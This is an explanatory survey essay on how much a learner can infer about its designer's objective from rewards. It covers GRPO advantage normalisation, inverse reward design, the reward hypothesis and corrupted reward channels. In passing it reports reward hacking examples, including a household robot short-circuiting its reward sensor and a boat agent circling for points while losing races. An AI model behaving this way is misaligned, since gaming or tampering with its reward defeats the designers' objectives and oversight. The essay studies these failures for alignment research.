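Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a variant of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantages are ±0.5 for (0, 0, 1, 1) and ±1 for (3, 3, 5, 5). The correct drug dose again counts for 100 times as much as the greeting. But the method still subtracts the mean, so f(x) still disappears.

| Change to the reward | Bradley–Terry preferences | Penalised optimum | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
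|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add f(x) | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Double every reward | Different | Different | Same | Doubled |
| Double the rewards for one prompt | Different | Different | Same | Doubled for that prompt |
| Change the gaps but not the order | Different | Different | Same in groups of two, usually different in larger ones | Different |

Without a penalty, doubling every advantage only doubles the size of each update. Liu, Chen and colleagues drop the penalty when a fixed rule checks the answers, as in mathematics. The overall scale of the reward then mainly affects the speed of training, but the relative scale of rewards on different prompts still determines how training trades off performance between them.

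The division matters even when every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, because the standard deviation depends on how hard the question is for the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update equals a direction, from wrong answers towards right ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation σ. Without the division, the multiplier is σ². For groups of eight, this gives:

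| Correct answers out of 8 | Multiplier with the division | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Evenly split groups have the largest multiplier with or without the division. A group with only one correct answer has 66% of that multiplier with the division and 44% without it. This relative increase is what Liu, Chen and colleagues mean when they say the division favours very easy and very hard questions.

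According to Bay and Yearick, training with large groups maximises the average success rate p without the division, and the average of 2·arcsin(√p) with it. Under the second objective, raising the success rate on a hard question from 5% to 15% adds 0.34, while raising it on another question from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20. A designer who cares equally about every correct answer would value both improvements equally. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with known success rates, extremely easy or hard problems account for 24.7% of the gradient with the division, up from 13.9% without it.

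If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero with or without the division, so complete success and complete failure have the same effect on the update. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math are all right or all wrong.

These groups, which contribute nothing to an update, may matter more than the division for hard prompts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that in training runs with groups of eight, hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. When hard prompts did contribute, the division multiplied their rewards by 2.84, only 17% more than the 2.43 for easy prompts.

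The division can still have a large effect on the final policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates where training settles when the reward includes a bonus for diverse answers, and finds that the division moves this point by up to 0.19. Models with 9 billion parameters, trained with group sizes of four and eight, ended up within 0.01 of the predicted points.

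#### Several rewards at once

Designers often add up separate rewards, such as those for correctness and format. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO then can't distinguish between answers with the same total. A correct but badly formatted answer can get the same advantage as a wrong but well-formatted one. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because the rewards have already been added together by that step.

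Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, instead normalise each reward separately before adding them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, their method scored higher than GRPO on both rewards. GRPO without the division improved correctness about as much, but didn't converge on the format reward.

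Normalising each reward separately keeps the rewards distinct but removes their scales. Giving correctness a wider range no longer makes it count for more, so the designer has to express that priority through weights, which Liu, Dong and colleagues apply after normalising.

### Gaps in real preference data

In theory, unlimited Bradley–Terry data determine everything about the reward except f(x), but real data leave much more undetermined. *Learning from Failures* (2025) models the reward as a weighted sum of the features in a frozen network's representation of an answer, and notes that many sets of weights can explain the same preferences. If the preferred and rejected answers never differ in some combination of features, the data don't constrain the weight on that combination. With 4,096 features and 1,000 pairs, at least 3,096 dimensions of the weights remain free, even if we know every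 preference probability exactly. The paper narrows the possibilities by concentrating on pairs that the current reward model gets wrong.

More pairs don't help if the features always vary together. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every pair, a reward for length can fit the preferences as well as a reward for accuracy. The two rewards would score a long, wrong answer differently, and a language model trained on the reward for length would learn to write such answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that reward models can exploit such spurious correlations and that methods for recovering the hidden causes behind data need further assumptions.

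Another problem is that labellers don't all want the same thing. Suppose half of them would give A a reward 2 higher than B, and the other half would do the opposite. The first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second 12%, which averages to 50%, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives A and B the same reward, although no labeller would. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, list such differences and user-specific confounders among the obstacles to reward models that work on new prompts. They argue for targeted interventions when collecting preferences. For the length problem, for example, a researcher could write pairs in which the accurate answer is the shorter one.

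Even knowing the exact reward wouldn't be enough to predict a model's behaviour in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what behaviour reveals about an agent's world model, which includes its rewards and its beliefs about how its environment works. It examines which actions remain possible given our uncertainty about that world model, instead of trying to identify the reward.

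### What the update discards and what a model could read

In GRPO, rewards normally affect the model only through its updates. Suppose two designers train copies of a model on the same prompts with the same random numbers. One gives 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, and the other gives 3 and 5. If δ is negligible, every update is the same, so the two models end up with identical weights. Nobody could tell which reward a model was trained with by questioning it or examining its weights.

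If the designers put the scoring rule in the prompt, the models could read that one designer gives a reward of 3 even for a wrong answer, which the updates would never show them. Likewise, a rule for drug doses and greetings would show that one is worth 100 times as much as the other, and separate scores for correctness and format would show how the designer had divided the total.

GRPO's update rule would still discard these differences, because it would compute the same advantages for doses and greetings as before, whatever the prompt said about their importance. That text could affect the model's behaviour only through how the model interprets it, which depends on what the model has already learned about people who write such rules.

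## What can a learner infer about its designer's objective from the reward it is given?

A learner that can read its reward function knows whether the corridor's designer wrote the bonus or the fine. What it can infer about her objective from that choice depends on how designers turn objectives into rewards.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, formalized how someone might choose a reward. Their formulation includes an agent with a particular learning algorithm, a set of reward functions the agent could have, a distribution over environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's behavior over its lifetime. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness. Singh and colleagues were thinking of evolution, but fitness can equally stand for a designer's objective, and the best reward function does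 not have to resemble that objective.

In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each with one number for every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps. This reward did best:

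| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward that copied fitness would be the same whether or not the agent was thirsty. But every reward that outperformed the best reward of that kind gave a hungry agent less when it was also thirsty, and a difference of 0.04 worked best. Someone who read the table of rewards would reasonably think that the designer minds thirst for its own sake.

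Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that differences between an agent's reward and its designer's objective help because agents have limits. In their experiments, a bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, and the designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible. They added a second reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently in its current location.

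In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The extra reward made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, because it acted at random. It also didn't help a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, which could always find its way to the worm. The reward helped birds with planning depths in between a great deal, and in some cases it made up for two missing steps of planning.

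In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see the worm until it reached it.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 |
| Gets a reward only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Has the best reward they found | 0.0745 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

The best reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty. A learner that took these weights literally would infer that the designer cares nearly seven times as much about novelty as about eating worms.

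A reward like this may not even be in the same equivalence class as the objective. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, note that the best reward for a limited agent often leads to behaviour different from what the objective itself would eventually produce. So a learner could be wrong to assume that its reward has the same optimal policies as the objective, even if its designer made no mistakes.

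*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the proxy only approximates them. From the reward alone, a learner can't easily tell whether its designer left something out by accident or changed the reward on purpose to help the learner.

### An argument that the reward can't reveal the objective

Suppose we set these complications aside and assume that the reward is in the right class. There is still an argument that a learner can't infer anything more from it:

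1. The designer chose the reward for the behaviour it produces in training.
2. Every reward in the class produces that behaviour.
3. Nothing else guided her choice.

If all three premises are true, the designer could just as well have drawn the reward at random from the class. She would have drawn from the same class under any two objectives that agree on the value of every behaviour, so the particular reward can't help the learner decide between them.

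We can express this with Bayes' rule. The odds between two objectives, once the learner has seen the reward, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(designer writes this reward | first objective) / P(designer writes this reward | second objective).

The premises make this ratio 1, so the odds don't change.

Suppose the designer in the corridor example wants either to have parcels arrive or to save time, and the learner initially assigns these goals equal probability. The learner then observes a fine of 1 per step. The table shows what it should conclude under four invented accounts of how designers choose between the bonus and the fine.

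| How designers choose | Chance of a fine if she wants parcels to arrive | Chance of a fine if she wants to save time | Chance that she wants to save time, given the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| They usually write down what they want | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| They nearly always write fines, out of habit | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| They usually write down what they want, but half of those who would have written a bonus switch to a fine to speed up learning | 55% | 95% | 63% |

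The learner sees the same fine in every row. How much that tells it about the designer depends entirely on which row describes her.

#### Did she choose the reward for its behaviour?

Many designers probably don't compare rewards by the behaviour they produce. Sorg and colleagues say that a designer typically gives the agent her own reward. If she does, the first premise is false, and the learner can read her objective from the reward function, apart from anything she forgot to include.

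The last row of the table also has a practical basis. Singh and colleagues found that rewards that were positive for eating and 0 otherwise did very badly in the hunger experiment. They suggest that without negative rewards, the agents' near-zero initial estimates weren't optimistic enough to make them explore. A designer who knew this might choose a penalty even if she had no interest in saving time.

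#### Does every reward in the class produce the same behaviour?

The second premise holds for agents that optimise perfectly, but an agent that looks only at the immediate reward and breaks ties at random behaves differently under the three rewards. With the bonus, it chooses at random in state 1 and goes forward in state 2. With the fine, every step earns −1, so it chooses at random in both states. With the shaped reward from Φ = (9, 10, 0), staying put earns less than going forward in both states, so it goes forward in both.

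A designer who knew that her agent was this short-sighted would choose the shaped reward. We could infer from her choice how far ahead she thought the agent could plan, but not whether she minds delay for its own sake.

In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the reward changes as the learner improves. In one example, the learner starts by choosing actions at random, and the designer's first reward gives the lowest possible number to one very bad action and the highest to all the others. Once the learner stops taking that action, a new reward gives the lowest number to another bad action as well. Anyone who saw only the first reward would think the designer objected to only one action.

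#### Did anything else guide her choice?

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) describes a designer who violates the third premise. She starts with a reward that represents the task and changes it so that the agent adopts a policy from an admissible set. She tries to keep the change small, as measured by the Euclidean distance between the two rewards, so among rewards that lead to the same policy, she prefers the one closest to the original.

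A learner that knew its designer preferred small changes to her original reward could infer that the original was probably close to the reward it received. It could not infer this from the equivalence class alone, because a class contains rewards that are arbitrarily far apart. If the designer had instead chosen the reward at random, a learner that wrongly assumed this preference would be just as confident, without good reason.

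### Inverse reward design

An algorithm that uses any of this needs a specific model of the designer. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes one. The learner is given its proxy reward, the training environment the designer had in mind, the other proxies she could have written, and a model of how she expected agents to respond to each proxy. From these it must infer the true reward, which expresses her objective.

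They assume that every reward is a weighted sum of features. If φ(ξ) lists the features of a trajectory ξ, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, then a reward with weights w gives the trajectory a total of w·φ(ξ). Let w\* be the true weights, w̃ the proxy's weights and M̃ the training environment. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

where the average is over the trajectories of an agent that follows the proxy w̃ in M̃. She chooses among rewards as a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses among actions. If β is 0, she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows, she becomes more likely to pick one that leads to the best behaviour by her own standards.

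Write φ̃ for the average features that the proxy produces in training. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the proxies that she could have written. Since Z(w) covers every proxy, it doesn't depend on the one she chose. The proxy affects the result only through φ̃, so two proxies that produce the same average features in training lead to the same conclusions about her objective.

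#### A choice between grass and dirt

Suppose a robot can reach a target by a short route over grass or a longer one over dirt. The designer can write one of three proxies. A and B send the robot over dirt, and C sends it over grass. She writes A, β is 1, and the learner considers three objectives equally likely beforehand:

| Objective | Value of the dirt route | Value of the grass route | Chance that she writes A | Probability after seeing A |
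|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass | 5 | 2 | 48.8% | 47.8% |
| Avoid grass and lava | 5 | 2 | 48.8% | 47.8% |
| Arrive quickly | 2 | 5 | 4.5% | 4.4% |

The proxy is strong evidence against "arrive quickly" as the designer's objective. It gives no evidence about how the designer views lava, because neither route has any. If the designer had written B instead of A, all the probabilities would be the same, even if B had a huge penalty for lava and A had none.

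The formula therefore builds in the first and third premises of the argument above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the conclusion and use it. They want the learner to treat two rewards as equally likely if they would have produced similar behaviour in training, whichever one the designer wrote. A learner that knows its training environment can then work out which parts of its reward the designer had a reason to get right.

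They compare this with how people interpret language. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually implies that some aren't, because otherwise she would have said "all". In their model, a learner can't similarly infer that a designer doesn't mind lava because she wrote no penalty for it, if the training environment has no lava. The penalty would change nothing there, so she has no reason to write one even if she dislikes lava. If a designer instead lists her dislikes as they occur to her, leaving out lava would be some evidence that she doesn't mind it, because she would probably have included it if she had thought of it and disliked it.

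Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts, the first of which uses a random sample of proxies. The second works out how an agent would behave under the proxy in training, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them. In the second, the learner has the complete reward function but deliberately reduces it to behaviour.

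#### Lavaland

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which she never considered. The experiments measured how often the robot entered lava, in four versions of the task:

- The robot has a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava.
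- The robot has two sensors that always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- The robot sees 50 numbers for each square, which vary with the terrain. Its proxy comes from a linear regression on 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target squares.
- The robot sees the same 50 numbers, but a classifier first labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy depends on the label.

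In the last two versions, the intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava more reliably than robots that took the proxy literally. The results with regression were much like those with separate indicators. The classifier made the task harder for every method, partly because it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

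The robots in the experiment avoided the lava by combining inverse reward design with planning for the worst case. They sampled many sets of weights that fitted the proxy, and chose a route that did well even when the least favourable weights applied to each square. Inverse reward design would not have been enough by itself. If a robot assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth 10 or −10, the square's expected value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward would cross it to save a few steps.

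A robot that plans this way avoids lava because lava's reward is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. The experiment also provides little evidence about real designers, since the researchers supplied the proxies themselves. They leave studies with people and models of systematically biased designers to future work.

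#### Asking the designer more than once

A learner can get more evidence by asking the designer for several rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment, then combines the proxies with a version of the same formula. In the example with grass and dirt, one proxy makes "avoid grass" about 11 times as likely as "arrive quickly". A second environment with the same result would raise that ratio to about 116.

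This calculation assumes that the designer, given her objective, writes each proxy independently. If she exaggerates penalties for grass in every environment, the learner will count the same habit as new evidence each time.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, let the learner choose which questions to ask. In their example, Alice designs an agent that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises only the price, sees the agent pick a $6 flight with a layover, and adds a penalty for stops. The agent now picks the $7 nonstop flight, the best one available, so she thinks she has finished. But she forgot to penalise overnight flights, because the agent never picked one in training.

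A learner can find out whether its designer would pay more to avoid flying overnight by asking her to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would make the agent buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the one she wants, but by choosing the second reward she shows that she would rather pay $2 more than fly overnight.

A designer's final proxy mainly shows which behaviour she likes best. Asking her to compare proxies in pairs also shows how she ranks the rest. If she never makes mistakes, choosing the best of five proxies has 5 possible results, but comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 120 possible orders. Knowing an agent's optimal policy differs in the same way from knowing how its reward ranks all policies.

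Mindermann and colleagues tested the idea on sets of 100 flights, each with 20 features, and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five answers, small questions led to better decisions in new environments than full inverse reward design, even when they chose the questions at random. Choosing the most informative questions helped further. Questions about simple weighted sums were enough to infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features.

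The answers came from simulated designers that followed the formula exactly, so the learner's model of them was correct by construction. The inference still depends only on the behaviour that each reward produces. However many questions the learner asks, it can't distinguish two objectives whose values match for every behaviour in the training environment, and Mindermann and colleagues note that it can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears there.

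### Objectives that no reward expresses

Inverse reward design also assumes that the designer's objective is a reward function, even if she failed to write it down. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly what this requires.

They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward for each step, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth concerns what happens when we add the same step t to the start of two histories A and B. In terms of a utility u, it requires

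u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

so the extra step can weaken the preference between A and B but can't reverse it. If the axioms hold, the preference determines the reward up to scale. Potential-based shaping isn't a source of ambiguity here, because the preference covers histories of every length, much like comparisons between fragments.

#### When the designer sees more than the agent

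Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to a designer who has her own observations. Suppose the designer of the corridor has a camera in room 3 and gives a reward of 10 only if the parcel arrives intact. The agent sees which room it is in but not the parcel's condition. If 80% of parcels survive whatever the agent does, it gets 10 on four out of five arrivals and 0 on the rest.

An agent that receives only the reward values can't distinguish this designer from one who assigns rewards at random. If the agent can also read the reward function, it may find the word "intact" there and learn that the designer cares about something the agent can't observe.

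#### Sets and orderings of policies

Some goals violate the axioms, so no reward of this kind expresses them. Bowling and colleagues describe a 2021 paper by David Abel and others, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, in which a designer can state a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind of task, Abel and his co-authors found cases that no reward can capture if it depends only on the environment's current state and action.

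One of their counterexamples has two states, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each. For example, a designer might want a guard robot that patrols two halls in turn to check the left door in one hall and the right door in the other, without minding which hall gets which. If a reward made both of these policies optimal, checking either door would be optimal in both halls. The robot could then check the left door in both halls and still be optimal, which the designer doesn't want.

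The designer could solve the problem by adding a memory of the last door to the robot's state, as Abel and others showed in 2022. Or she could reward the robot for going left in the first hall and right in the second. The robot would then behave acceptably, but if it assumed its reward was her objective, it would conclude that she prefers this arrangement to the reverse.

The other counterexample requires a particular action in a state that the policy never reaches. Bowling and colleagues deliberately exclude such tasks because they count two policies as equally good if they always lead to the same histories.

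#### Limits and risk

A designer may also want to deliver parcels as fast as possible while breaking no more than 1% of them on average. Suppose a fast route breaks 2% and a slow route breaks none, so she prefers the slow one. Now suppose the robot will use the chosen route on only half its trips, and a route that breaks none on the other half. Choosing the fast route then breaks only 1% overall, so she prefers it. The independence axiom rules out this kind of reversal, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate it.

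A proxy for this goal would probably subtract a fixed amount of reward for each broken parcel. A learner that took this penalty literally would infer that the designer would accept any number of breakages in exchange for enough speed, when she actually has a limit.

Goals that depend on risk can cause the same difficulty. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that some objectives defined on the whole distribution of returns can't be turned into a reward, even if the agent's state includes a running total of the reward it has received. Inverse reward design can still give a confident answer when the designer has such an objective, because the only candidates it considers are rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that we can't expect it to work well unless the true reward, or something close to it, is among those candidates.

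### Separating goals from competence

To use any of these methods, we need to know how well the designer turns her objective into a reward. We can't learn this just by observing what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't separate a person's goals from her competence using behaviour alone.

They describe a person with a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all her skills and biases. An observer sees her policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores its reward and always produces π.

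For example, all of these pairs explain someone who always goes forward in the corridor:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 10 for arriving | Chooses the best policy |
| −10 for arriving | Chooses the worst policy |
| 0 everywhere | Always goes forward, whatever the reward |
| 1 for every step forward, 0 for staying | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |

This problem does not arise in the earlier results on learning from behaviour because they assume a known planner, such as a Boltzmann-rational one. If the planner is unknown, even watching the person in many environments may not help.

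#### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
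2. Given the policy, a short program can produce the pair in which the planner always follows that policy and the reward is 0. So this empty explanation is close to the simplest possible.
3. Given any pair, a short program can reverse the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it has. The new pair produces the same policy and is about equally complex, so simplicity can't tell a goal from its opposite.

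They also argue that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the empty one, because it must specify how strong each of her biases is. In one study they cite, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a realistic account would have to include such details. This last step is a conjecture, which they support with mostly qualitative arguments. If it is right, a preference for simple explanations would favour the wrong one.

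#### A designer of unknown skill

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument seems to apply to reward designers too, although they don't discuss this case. The designer's behaviour is the reward she writes, and her planner is the way she gets from an objective to a reward. For any objective and any reward, some way of designing rewards leads from that objective to that reward. A bonus for arriving could come from a competent designer who wants the parcel delivered, or from one who wants it to stay where it is and gets every sign wrong.

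In the formula for inverse reward design, the designer's skill β and her true weights w appear only as the product βw, so reversing the signs of both leaves every probability unchanged. So does doubling β and halving w, which means the learner can't tell a skilled designer with mild preferences from a less skilled one with strong preferences.

In the example with grass and dirt, proxy A makes "avoid grass" about 11 times as likely as "arrive quickly" if β is 1. If there is a 10% chance that β is −1 instead, the ratio falls to about 5. If β is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the learner can't infer anything from the proxy about which of the two objectives the designer has.

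#### Replies

It is hard to believe that half of all designers want the opposite of what they reward. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often reach the same conclusions. Behaviour and simplicity can't justify those conclusions, so people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few weak ones will be enough. One example is the assumption that β is positive, which rules out every designer who rewards the opposite of what they want. Few people would object to it.

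The result about simplicity also depends on the programming language. In a language built around human psychology, a realistic account of a person might have the shortest description, but choosing such a language would be another way of making normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their theorem is false for some languages and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

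A third reply is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an attempt that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. For a designer, we could give her several objectives and ask her to write a reward for each. If she writes fines when the objective is to save time and bonuses when it is to deliver parcels, then the fine in the corridor is good evidence that she wants to save time. This assumes that she really pursues the objectives we give her and writes rewards for her own objectives in the same way.

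## What can reward alone never reveal, however much of it there is?

Suppose a learner has trained in one environment until it has taken every possible step there many thousands of times. It knows the exact reward for each step and all the transition probabilities, so it can't learn anything else about its designer's objective from more reward in the same environment.

If two objectives would have led the designer to give the same rewards, observing those rewards, however many there are, doesn't change the relative odds of the two objectives.

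Two objectives can produce the same rewards in every situation the learner meets and still differ in situations it never meets. They can also differ in whether a rewarded event matters for itself or only as a means to something else, and in whether the reward stands for something in the world or for the signal that reports it.

### What training never shows

Suppose the corridor has a side room that stays locked throughout training. One designer keeps dangerous chemicals in it and would hate for the robot to enter, and another wouldn't mind. Both give a reward of 10 for entering state 3 and 0 for everything else. If someone later unlocks the door, the robot's whole reward history is useless for deciding whether to go in.

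A learner that can read its reward function can look up the reward for entering the room. But its designer had no reason to get that number right, just as the designer in Lavaland had no reason to think about lava.

Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. Suppose that in training, state 3 is also the only room with a blue door, and the learner assumes that the designer's objective is a weighted sum of the two features. It has one equation for two unknown weights, because they must add up to 10. The table shows three of the infinitely many solutions:

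| Weight on room 3 | Weight on a blue door | Reward in training | Value of room 3 with a white door | Value of another room with a blue door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | −20 | 10 | 30 | −20 |

Repainting the door for a single episode would resolve the ambiguity, if the designer's reward reflected her objective. In the transfer theorems, an observer went wrong in a new environment because she had inferred the wrong reward from behaviour, but here the learner can go wrong even with the right reward for every step it has seen.

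### Means and ends

The corridor reward shaped with Φ = (0, 5, 0) gives 4.5 for moving from state 1 to state 2. A designer could have chosen this reward only to speed up learning, or because they value the midpoint for its own sake.

The two designers would disagree if the robot could step back from state 2 to state 1, which it can't do in training. The first would give that step a reward of −5, as the shaping formula requires, so a round trip would be worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The second might give it a reward of 0, and going back and forth for ever would then be worth 4.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …) = 23.7, compared with 9 for walking to the end.

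Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

It might seem harmless to confuse the two, since an agent that values the means would at least do the task the way a person would. Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous. They say that a proxy *conflates* reward and value if, apart from scale and an added constant, it equals

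(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward for being in a state, V is the optimal value of the state, and β is greater than 0 and at most 1.

The example has three states, with rewards of 0, −1 and a large value M. An agent in the first state tries to leave and succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the second state, where it can either stay or move to the third. From the third state, it returns to the first.

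Suppose ε = 0.01 and M = 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. If the proxy gives 5 for the second state because it is on the way to the third, then under the proxy, staying in the second state earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns only 105/102 = 1.03. The agent stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this result if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

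A proxy that conflates reward and value gives an agent a bonus at every step it spends in a useful state. Potential-based shaping also rewards the agent for reaching that state, but it subtracts the potential when the agent leaves, so the agent can't profit by lingering.

People can create such proxies without meaning to. Suppose someone comparing two short clips of behaviour judges each by its rewards plus the value of its final state, but the learning algorithm assumes that she considers only the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the algorithm learns V plus a constant instead of r. The earlier result that noisy comparisons of fragments completely determine the reward depended on the algorithm's assumption being true.

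Marklund and colleagues prove the disastrous outcome only for the three-state example. They expect similar trouble where an agent can't often visit high-reward states but can easily linger in states that lead to them. They concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings.

### When the signal may be wrong

In the examples so far, the learner has received the rewards its designer meant to give. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop that assumption. In their model, each state s has a true reward, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

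Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best policy for someone who knows the true reward function. Under these assumptions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, where a state with true reward x has true reward 1 − x instead. The mirror world's corruption function reverses this change before applying C, the original world's corruption function. The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a higher true reward in one means an equally lower one in the other.

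Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 when it bakes cakes. Either the sensor is right, or it reports 1 minus the true reward. Over 100 steps, the robot's options are:

| Policy | True reward if the sensor is right | True reward if the sensor is reversed | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stand in the shower | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Always bake | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Spend half the time on each | 60 | 40 | 40 |

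Standing in the shower for another million steps would not help the robot, because it would only receive more rewards of 1. The best it can do is hedge, which halves its worst-case regret.

#### Assumptions that help

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues assume that the designer has made certain states safe from corruption, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They reject the more obvious assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because it fails in all their examples, including a boat-racing agent that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon while losing every race.

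An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward can still do badly. Even in an environment where the agent can go anywhere and most states have a fairly high true reward, its regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 10 such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. This happens because the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a corrupt state's reward against.

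The agent can overcome this if it also gets information about a state's reward from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. They prove that it can then learn the whole true reward function, provided it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote among the reports. If at most one state is corrupt, three reports are enough, because at least two must be correct.

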